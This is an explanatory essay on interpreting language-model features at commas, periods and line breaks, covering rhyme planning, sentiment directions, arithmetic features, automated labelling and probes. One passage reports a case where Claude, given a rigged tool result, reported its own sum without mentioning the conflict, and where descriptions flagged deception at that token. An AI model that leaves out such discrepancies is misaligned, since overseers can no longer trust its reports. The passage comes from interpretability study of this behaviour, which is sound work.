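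In the Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens. That share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, but it still leaves many features whose effects aren't tied to particular words. Some of them act through attention. Multiplying d_i by a head's key matrix shows whether a feature makes that head attend more to the feature's token. When the researchers removed features that scored highly on this measure, attention to the token typically changed 9 to 37 times as much as when they removed other features of the same size. A feature at a line break could therefore matter without promoting any word, by leading later tokens to attend to the line break.

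A feature's content is harder to measure than its activation or effect, because we can only infer it from the feature's activations and how the model uses them. One way to define content is as what must be true for the activation to be accurate. If a low sentiment score at a comma is accurate exactly when the clause before it is negative, then the score's content is that the clause is negative.

### Three readings of "rabbit"

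Suppose the same "rabbit" feature is active on the word "rabbit" in a story and at the line break in the carrot couplet. On the constant-content reading, the feature stands for rabbits, or the word "rabbit", in both places, and the position determines whether the model has read the word or intends to write it. Similarly, "milk" refers to the same thing on a shopping list and on a receipt, but on the list it is something to buy and on the receipt it is something already bought.

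This reading assumes that a feature adds the same direction to the vector wherever it is active, and that later layers can tell the positions apart. The first assumption holds for sparse autoencoders because d_i is fixed and only the strength f_i varies. As for the second, models have features that could help later layers distinguish positions. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, point to one in Gemma 2 9B that is active on every token after a punctuation mark.

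A feature's position can't always determine its role, though. If one line ends in "carrot" and the model plans to end the next in "rabbit", features for both words could be active at the line break between the two lines, "carrot" as a record and "rabbit" as a plan. Something other than position would have to distinguish them, such as another feature or the layer in which each appears.

On the effect reading, an activation means what it makes the model do, since it does nothing until later computation uses it. On the word "rabbit" in a story, the feature might make "hopped" more likely as the next word. At the line break, it leads the model to write a comparison and then a rhyme. Because these effects differ, the feature would have different meanings in the two places.

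Causal attention is a problem for this view. The vector at the comma after "John hates parties," can't depend on anything that follows. One version of the story might end with "John feels very" and another with a question about the weather. The comma's vector is the same in both, but it affects the answer only in the first. If its meaning were its effect in each text, whether it meant anything would depend on words the model hadn't yet processed when it computed the vector.

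A defender of the effect reading can reply that a feature's meaning is the whole pattern of effects it *would* have across possible continuations, which makes the meaning stable again. But we then have to say what those effects have in common, and the obvious answer is that they all depend on John's dislike of parties, which is a statement about content. The effect reading also can't easily explain mistakes. If the score at the comma is positive after "John hates parties," we would like to say that the model misrepresented the clause, but if the score's meaning is only its effects, it has no content that could be wrong.

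However, this reading plausibly accounts for the rhyme information that most open models hold at the newline but don't use. A researcher can decode the information there, but it has little meaning within the model if no later computation responds to it.

On the separate-features reading, the model has different features for a word it has read, a word it plans to write and a word it is about to write, so no feature needs to change its meaning. This separation would be useful at the line break, where Claude has to represent "rabbit" without writing it as the next word. A single feature that both stored the word and promoted it would make Claude more likely to write it too early.

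Whether a study finds one feature for "rabbit" or two depends on the dictionary as well as the model. A small dictionary may merge uses that a large one would split. Tigges and colleagues suspect that even their sentiment direction could split into several more specific ones.

### Do the planned-word features also fire on the word itself?

At least one feature means the same thing in both places. Lindsey and colleagues report that "green", the planned-word feature they injected into the carrot couplet, is also active on the word "green" in a variety of contexts, including misspellings. The same feature therefore represents both a word in the text and a word planned for later, which is evidence against always treating the two as separate.

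A "rabbit" feature does not mean the same thing at a line break as on the word "rabbit". In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, but the test prompt stopped before the last word, so the test could not show whether they would fire on "rabbit" once Claude had written it.

The result for "green" supports but does not prove the constant-content reading. The feature's name comes largely from ordinary text that contains the word, and someone who had seen the feature only in poems might have called it "planned ending: green". The shared feature shows that the vectors at the two positions have something in common, even though a dictionary of 30 million features had room for a separate feature at each. Other features at the line break could still mark the word as a plan.

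The evidence suggests that Claude has separate features for a word it is about to write, such as the *say "rabbit"* group just before the rhyme. The same study found a similar division outside poetry. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Its "Texas" features are active, but it doesn't write "Texas". Another group of features, *say a capital*, feeds into *say Austin*.

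The researchers tested this division by changing the features. When they suppressed the *say a capital* group, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, it wrote "Sacramento". Claude therefore seems able to represent a state as a step in its computation without tending to name that state next.

The features that Jacopin injected also promote a word directly. Injecting one made the next line open with its word instead of changing the line's rhyme. These features were not normally active at the last token before the rhyme, but injecting one there could make its word likely. We therefore can't infer what a feature can do at a position from whether it is normally active there.

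The separate-features reading predicts three kinds of feature, for a word in the text, a planned word, and a word about to come. These results support only two, because the same "green" feature represents both the word in the text and the planned word, while a word about to come has its own features. The evidence for sharing comes from one feature in one model.

### One sentiment direction on adjectives and commas

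Sentiment is a better test of whether a feature means the same thing at different tokens, because Tigges and colleagues fitted their sentiment direction only at adjectives and then used it at other tokens. The direction also captured sentiment at verbs such as "enjoyed" and "hated", which they had left out of the fit. Removing it at the commas in real reviews reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one.

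That last result also implies that the component at a comma pushed the model in the correct direction more often than not, as it does at an adjective. Removing the differences between commas weakened the model's preference for the right answer on average. If a positive value at a comma had nothing to do with a positive review, removing those differences would have helped as often as it hurt.

The direction also reflects more than the adjectives' embeddings. On the Stanford reviews, swapping the component along this direction worked best near the middle of the model. If the direction reflected only the embeddings, we might expect the swap to work best in the first or last layer. Tigges and colleagues speculate that the model forms an abstract concept of sentiment in the middle layers.

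The model could still represent sentiment at commas along a slightly different direction from the one it uses at adjectives. Suppose that clause sentiment has its own direction c, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the adjective direction u. A vector of length 1 along c then has a component of 0.8 along u and √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 perpendicular to it. Removing u at the comma would remove most of the clause sentiment, so the test would seem to show that adjectives and commas share a single direction. However, replacing the whole comma vectors did hardly any more damage than removing u, which is evidence against a separate direction.

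But the task only asks whether a review is positive or negative. Tigges and colleagues say they may have found the main component shared by several sentiment directions rather than a universal one. Answering questions about *what* the writer liked might depend on differences that don't matter for classifying the whole review.

In the party stories, the model also has to link the sentiment stored at each comma to the right person. The sentiment alone doesn't identify that person, so the comma's position or other information in its vector must. This is close to the constant-content reading's claim about role.

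### When "4 + 5" is an answer and when it is a step

Claude's arithmetic features provide a test in which the content is easy to state. One feature in the study responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, so the result ends in 5. It is active for "36+59", but also in text that contains no visible addition. In a list of academic citations, it helps to predict the year 1995 for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and

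1959 + 36 = 1995

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The feature therefore seems to represent the same arithmetic in a citation as in a sum. Suppressing it had only a weak direct effect on the output. Most of its influence passed through other features that represent the result, so a list of the words it directly promotes would leave out much of its effect.

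The researchers illustrate "flexibility of computational role" with the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Claude correctly completes with 27. By default, the features for "4 + 5" push Claude towards writing "9", which would be wrong. But because other features indicate that the expression has a further step, the "4 + 5" features also feed into the multiplication that produces 27.

This supports the idea that a feature's content stays constant, but not the idea that position supplies its role. Both effects occur in the same prompt, and the type of expression, which other features represent, distinguishes them. A better version of the constant-content reading would say that the *context*, including the token's position, supplies the role. At the end of a line of verse, the relevant context might be the rhyme scheme, the line break and the request for a couplet.

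If a feature's meaning is its effect, the "4 + 5" features would have two meanings at once, "write 9" and "multiply 9 by 3". That describes the graph correctly but leaves out why the two belong together, which is that 4 + 5 is 9. The evidence is only a graph, which the researchers call suggestive. They report no intervention on this prompt like the one that changed 1995 to 1998.

### How much does an effect vary when the position stays the same?

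A feature may have one effect on a word and another at a comma. Before concluding that its meaning changes with position, we need to know how much its effect varies between two texts when the position is the same. Hoang and colleagues measured this in Gemma-2-2B by removing one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time from the residual stream after layer 12, in many different texts, and recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed.

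Let v_i be the vector of these changes in text i, scaled to a length of 1. For n texts, the agreement between the effects is the average similarity over all pairs:

C = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠k} v_i · v_k

If removing a feature lowers only "France" in every text, C is 1. If it lowers only "France" in two texts and only "Japan" in a third, the three pairs of texts have similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so C is 1/3.

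Few features had one consistent direction of effect. Features connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects limited to a handful of directions, while most features connected with following a pattern in the prompt had effects scattered over the vocabulary. In one task, the prompt is a string of random words that contains "all berry enlarged" and ends in "all berry", so the model should write "enlarged" next. A feature that helps with copying will support "enlarged" in this prompt and a different word in another prompt.

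The scattered features were still important. In a task where particular pairs of words stand for a label, removing nine of these features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

Such a feature changes word scores differently in every prompt, but it performs the same operation each time by helping the model continue an earlier pattern. On the effect reading, we therefore have to specify whether we are counting words or operations. If we count words, even a copying feature changes its meaning from prompt to prompt at the same position. Counting operations allows its meaning to stay constant while the words change.

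Lindsey and colleagues found a related difference when Claude gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the multilingual part of the circuit, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less influential features. Some of this gap may come from features that fell just below the cutoff in one language. Still, a feature can be active in equivalent texts without being equally important in each.

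A difference in a feature's effects between a word and a comma or line break suggests that its role has changed only if the effects differ more than they do between two words, or between two punctuation marks or line breaks of the same kind. Hoang and colleagues did not compare positions in this way. They selected the pattern-following features at the last token before the answer and varied the text.

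### Emotion vectors and the words they promote

Emotions might seem an ideal case, since a feature for guilt could be active on the word "ashamed" or at the boundary between a user's message and the model's reply. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic derived vectors for emotions in 2026, and *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeats part of their work on Gemma. Both studies asked which tokens each vector promotes. The calculation is a single multiplication, where v is the emotion vector and W_U the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores:

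scores = v · W_U

In the Anthropic study, the vector for guilt most strongly promoted "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". The lists for Gemma mixed relevant words with emoji, words from other languages, fragments such as "prou", and tokens with no clear connection to the emotion. According to the replication, this is unsurprising because the vectors came from English stories but Gemma's vocabulary covers many languages.

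The formula doesn't include the token where the vector is active, so it gives the same list for "ashamed" and for the turn boundary, even though the vector could represent different things at each. At "ashamed", a strong guilt vector may reflect the word itself. At the turn boundary, it could represent the user's feelings or the tone of the coming reply. A reply in a guilty tone would be more likely to begin with an apology than with the word "guilt", so much of the vector's effect at the turn boundary would have to come from later layers, which the multiplication skips. The lists show that the vectors are connected with the right emotions, but they are compatible with all three readings.

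### "The food was awful, but the service was lovely."

This invented review contains two opposite judgements separated by a comma, so it is a hard test for any claim about what a sentiment score means. Suppose we project the vectors onto the sentiment direction and get positive scores at the comma, "lovely" and the period.

At the comma, the score can't be about the service, because causal attention gives the comma access only to "The food was awful". If the comma holds a summary of that clause, its score should be negative, and a positive score could be an error. But zero might not be neutral for commas. If the average comma scores 0.9 and this one scores 0.4, it is 0.5 below average, which would correctly indicate a negative clause. A positive score might also reflect the clause that is likely to come next, since complaints in reviews are often followed by "but" and some praise, and in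 that case the score would be closer to a plan than to a summary.

The obvious explanation for a positive score at "lovely" is that the word is positive. In the first layers, the score may reflect nothing else. In later layers, it can also reflect the context, as when the score of "fail" in "You never fail" changes from negative to positive. In "The service was hardly lovely", we would expect the score of "lovely" to change from positive to negative. The same positive score at the same token could therefore reflect the word alone in layer 1 and a judgement of the service in layer 10. Even then, the score does not show that the service is what the writer liked.

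At the period, the whole sentence is available, and a positive score could stand for at least four different things. They can be told apart by changing the order of the clauses and the word that joins them. This table gives the sign we would expect at the period if "awful" and "lovely" are equally strong:

| What the score stands for | "The food was awful, but the service was lovely." | "The service was lovely, but the food was awful." | "The food was awful, and the service was lovely." |
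|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both clauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The last clause | + | − | + |
| Overall verdict, with more weight on what follows "but" | + | − | 0 |
| The service | + | + | + |

A positive score for the original review rules out only the first row. Each of the other rows summarises something about the text before the period, so we can't use the word "summary" to tell which of them is correct.

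A score of zero would be ambiguous too. Tigges and colleagues found a second direction, which responds to emotionally charged words whether they are positive or negative. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then

positive = x + y

negative = x − y

positive + negative = 2x

The sentiment cancels in the sum, but the charge doubles. A period after the mixed review could then score zero for sentiment and high for charge, while a period after "The food was on the table." would score near zero for both.

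## How should features, probes and steering be read at these positions?

A dictionary can hold millions of features, too many to check each one with sentences like the one about the food and the service, so researchers have another language model write the labels. Many also train probes on whichever token is convenient and steer at every token at once. These shortcuts often work for a feature that fires on the word "rabbit", but they can give the wrong answer at commas and line breaks.

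### Why so many labels only name the punctuation

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe how to label features automatically. They run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they give a labelling model 40 passages of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and it writes a short description. A scoring model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

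Suppose a feature is active at periods that end a complaint. Every marked token is a period, so the labelling model can output "sentence-ending period", which fits all the passages but leaves out the complaint. The marked token can also come near the beginning of a passage, in which case the complaint before it is cut off.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, had GPT5-mini label 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. For each feature, it saw the 16 passages with the strongest activations. Their appendix lists 17 features under "Punctuations", including these (labels shortened):

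| Feature | Label |
|---|---|
| 13631 | Sentence-final periods |
| 4451 | Sentence-final periods |
| 3618 | The sentence-final full stop |
| 8154 | Sentence-boundary punctuation, often in academic and historical prose |
| 27755 | End-of-sentence punctuation, especially before phrases such as "This is because" |

The first three labels are interchangeable. The features probably respond to different periods, since three features that always fired together would be redundant, but the labels leave out the difference. The label for 27755 mentions text after the period, which the feature can't have responded to. The feature may respond to whatever makes an explanation likely to follow, or GPT5-mini may just have described what came next in the 16 passages.

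The appendix also lists 21 features under "Markers". Most of their labels describe tokens inside double angle brackets, which the researchers' prompt used to mark the active tokens. GPT5-mini seems to have mistaken these brackets for part of the text, perhaps because the marked tokens had nothing obvious in common. If that is the reason, some of these features may depend on context that the labels don't mention.

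Labelling instructions differ in how much they allow for context. *FADE* (2025) tells the labelling model to focus on the active tokens and ignore the rest of the sentence unless absolutely necessary. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tells it to look at the text before those tokens as well. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses no labelling model and instead labels each feature with the five different tokens that have the highest activations. A feature that carries a summary at periods might therefore be labelled with five kinds of punctuation.

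A label that names only the token is sometimes right. According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), 76% of features were activated by a single token presented alone. However, a feature that fires on a lone period could fire more strongly on a period that follows a complaint.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many features represent more than a surface pattern. They sampled 1,000 features from a dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B-Base and examined ten strong activations of each. A feature passed if at least six of the ten passages shared a concept and no simple rule, such as a punctuation pattern, could explain them. 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% in a dictionary trained on the average vectors of whole passages. The test may be too strict for summaries, because a feature that fires only at periods could fail even if how strongly it fires depends on the preceding sentence.

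Paulo and colleagues' scores can help find labels that miss the content. In *fuzzing*, the scoring model receives passages with marked tokens and predicts whether the marks are in the right place. In *detection*, it receives whole passages without marks and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in them. The label "sentence-ending period" scores well in fuzzing if all the correct marks are on periods, but badly in detection because nearly every passage contains a period. Paulo and colleagues note that this combination is typical of labels that name a common token but not its context.

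### Features whose content changes with the text

Even a careful label can fail if a feature stands for different things in different texts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some of these come in pairs with opposite directions and switch when the text changes subject. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

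The researchers steered along such pairs while the model continued a text, and asked a judge model which feature's examples the continuation resembled more. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The researchers suggest that these features work like registers that hold the current topic, though they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe. If they are right, the best label would describe a feature's role, such as "current topic", and one would have to work out the specific topic from each text.

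Labels based on activating passages also predict the effects of steering poorly. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) discuss a feature that is active on text about business competition but makes a model write about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". To test labels, they gave a judge model three sets of generated text, one steered with the labelled feature and two with random features, and asked which set matched the label. For residual stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating passages and 56.5% of the time with labels based on the tokens the feature promotes, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

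These figures don't show what a feature does at a comma, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified each feature at every token. Their test of whether a label predicts activation uses the feature's highest activation anywhere in a passage, so it doesn't distinguish between a feature firing on "awful" and firing on the comma after it.

Steering at a single token is more informative. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, for example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude only at the bracket that closes the reward formula, and all its answers were still numbers.

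### Which token should a probe read?

Probes for a whole sentence often read only its last token. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* compares this with five ways of *pooling*, which combines all the tokens' vectors into one. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, with pooling and with the last token. The first three datasets contain positive or negative movie reviews, and the last contains texts that each express one of six emotions.

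| Dataset | 1B: pooled | 1B: last token | 3B: pooled | 3B: last token | 8B: pooled | 8B: last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 96.1 | 95.3 |
| IMDB | 94.0 | 90.1 | 95.2 | 91.8 | 95.8 | 92.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 89.4 | 87.9 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| Emotion | 78.8 | 68.3 | 82.2 | 69.4 | 86.9 | 68.9 |

Probes that classify reviews as positive or negative do nearly as well on the last token as on pooled tokens, except on IMDB, which has the longest texts. The reported scores are the best on the test set across many layers and probe types, and they compare five pooling methods with only one last-token method. Picking the best scores this way could easily produce differences of about a point.

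The gap of 10 to 18 points for emotions is too large for that, but it doesn't show that the model stores emotions somewhere other than the last token. The best pooled probes for this task mostly used layer 0 or 1, where attention has had little chance to move information between tokens. They probably detected emotional words such as "furious" directly. A pooled probe can do this even if the model never gathers information about the emotion at any one token.

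The type of pooling matters too. Suppose a review has 20 tokens, and its sentiment score is −4 at one comma and 0 everywhere else. The mean is −4/20 = −0.2, which a probe could easily miss, while the minimum is −4. This may be one reason why the combination of mean, maximum and minimum often did best. But the minimum doesn't show which token it came from. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) has the same problem, because it adds up each token's strongest features before classifying a text:

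F = Σ_t f_t

F is the same whether a feature fired on a word or on a comma.

Wang and colleagues' more recent comparison also favours larger units of text. Given one passage, they used features to find another from the same document that shared few words with it. The right passage was among the top five results 77.0% of the time with their best passage-level dictionary, and 64.1% with the best token-level one. In another test, they removed cue words such as "wait" from reasoning texts and looked for places where the writer abandons one approach for another. They found 66% of these cases with a passage-level dictionary and fewer than 5% with the token-level ones. But the dictionary that did best at retrieval had also learned to predict a neighbouring passage, so averaging may not explain all of its lead.

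None of the methods in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* examines punctuation separately. To test whether sentiment is concentrated at commas, one would train the same kind of probe at the same layer on the comma, on the last word before it and on a neutral word such as "the". If the probe on the comma were no more accurate than the one on "the", there would be nothing special about the comma, even if both probes were highly accurate.

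### How far can we trust a description in plain English?

A natural language autoencoder describes the vector at one token in one text, so it doesn't need a fixed label for each feature. Its descriptions can include false details, as the one for the carrot couplet did. To measure how common these are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions' claims about that text. They report that false claims occur "at a substantial rate", and that this rate stayed roughly the same throughout training.

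Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text doesn't mention. Deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstructed vector more than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

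Checking whether a claim repeats across tokens is more practical. The researchers produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier tokens. This makes sense because each description starts from a different vector, so an invented detail is unlikely to reappear at the next token, while the subject of a text stays in the residual stream for many tokens. But the same model writes all the descriptions, so it could also repeat a wrong guess.

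This rule could lead us to reject a true claim at a comma or a line break. If a model stores something only at the line break, descriptions of the tokens around it won't include it. In one of the researchers' examples, the lack of repetition was informative. Claude had worked out that a sum was 491, but a rigged tool returned 492, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

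Descriptions at line breaks may also sound more like plans than they should. Before the main training, the autoencoder learned from summaries in which another Claude model listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. That Claude model was instructed to say which tokens to expect next and to comment on the last token. The autoencoder may therefore describe expected text at any token, whether or not the model being studied has a plan there. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. They checked only claims about the text, so the results don't show how often claims about Claude's plans are true.

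### Testing a feature that fires on a comma

The following example and its numbers are invented. Suppose a sparse autoencoder for an open model has a feature labeled "comma at the end of a clause". We suspect the feature records that the clause before the comma contains a complaint.

**Split the activations by token type.** We take a random sample of text, not just the passages with the strongest activations, and sort the tokens by their role:

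| Token | How often the feature is active | Mean strength when active |
|---|---|---|
| Comma after a complaint | 85% | 6.0 |
| Comma after any other clause | 30% | 0.8 |
| Comma in a list or a number | 2% | 0.5 |
| Negative adjective | 40% | 3.1 |

The label would be right if the first two rows were about equal, but the feature responds much more to complaints. It is also active on negative adjectives, so it may stand for negative judgements in general. Sorting by character alone isn't enough, because the same mark can have different roles. For example, *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a feature for titles such as "Mr" and the periods after them, which don't end a sentence.

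**Change the text before the comma.** We then measure the feature at the same comma after different clauses:

| Clause | Strength at the comma |
|---|---|
| The soup was cold and bland, | 6.2 |
| The bread was stale and hard, | 5.8 |
| The soup was warm and tasty, | 0.4 |
| The soup was hardly ever bland, | 1.0 |

The feature responds to complaints about different foods, and the last row suggests that it follows the clause's meaning and not just the word "bland". If all four values were about 6, it would only mark the comma. The clauses should have the same number of tokens, because Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also found features that track the distance from the last period or line break. Such a feature could seem to respond to the content if the clauses had different lengths.

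To compare continuations that end differently, we use two instructions, one asking for a review that ends in praise and the other for one that ends in a complaint. Each instruction is followed by the same clause, "The soup was cold and bland," and we check that the model's continuations do end differently. The instruction has to come before the clause because, with causal attention, text added after the comma can't change the feature's strength at the comma.

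If the feature's strength is 6.1 with one instruction and 6.2 with the other, the feature records the clause, not the planned ending. If the strengths are 1.5 and 6.2, it carries information about the ending. That information could be a plan, or attention may have copied the word "praise" from the instruction.

To test what a feature at a poem's line break represents, we could compare two first lines that end in the same sound but lead the model to plan different rhyme words. A feature for the sound would be active after both lines, while a feature for one of the planned words would be active after only one.

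**Change the feature at the comma alone.** We now add "My verdict on the soup is that it was" after the clause and measure how much the model prefers "bad" to "good". At the comma, we set the feature to its average for commas that end a clause:

h' = h − (f − m) d

Here f is the feature's strength, m is the average and d is the feature's decoder direction. As a control, we make a change of the same size in 50 random directions.

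| Change | Logit of "bad" minus logit of "good" |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Feature set to its average at the comma | 1.3 |
| Random directions at the comma | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Feature set to its average at every token | 0.6 |

Suppose the change at the comma lowers the preference by 0.7, half as much as the change at every token, and changes along random directions have almost no effect. This would show that the model uses the feature at the comma when it judges the soup. If only the change at every token had an effect, the model would probably be reading the complaint directly from the words. If the random directions lowered the preference just as much, the change would simply have disrupted the model.

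We should also try an unrelated ending, such as "The capital of France is". A large effect there would suggest general damage. We can also patch the whole vector from "The soup was warm and tasty," into the comma. If this changes the answer much more than the single feature did, other features at the comma must hold the rest of the information.

### Where the procedure can mislead

A random direction is a weak control because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have little effect on any particular answer. A better control uses other features that are active at the same comma with similar strength.

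Removing a feature that the model uses may also have no effect if the dictionary has split the complaint among several features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly the opposite direction. If one feature in such a pair stood for complaints and the other for praise, testing only the first would miss half of what the model stores along that axis.

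Some features in Gemma 2 2B track the distance from the start of a paragraph, but they didn't respond to line breaks that researchers added only for formatting. A line break inserted for a test may therefore look right to the experimenter but not play the same role in the model as a real one.
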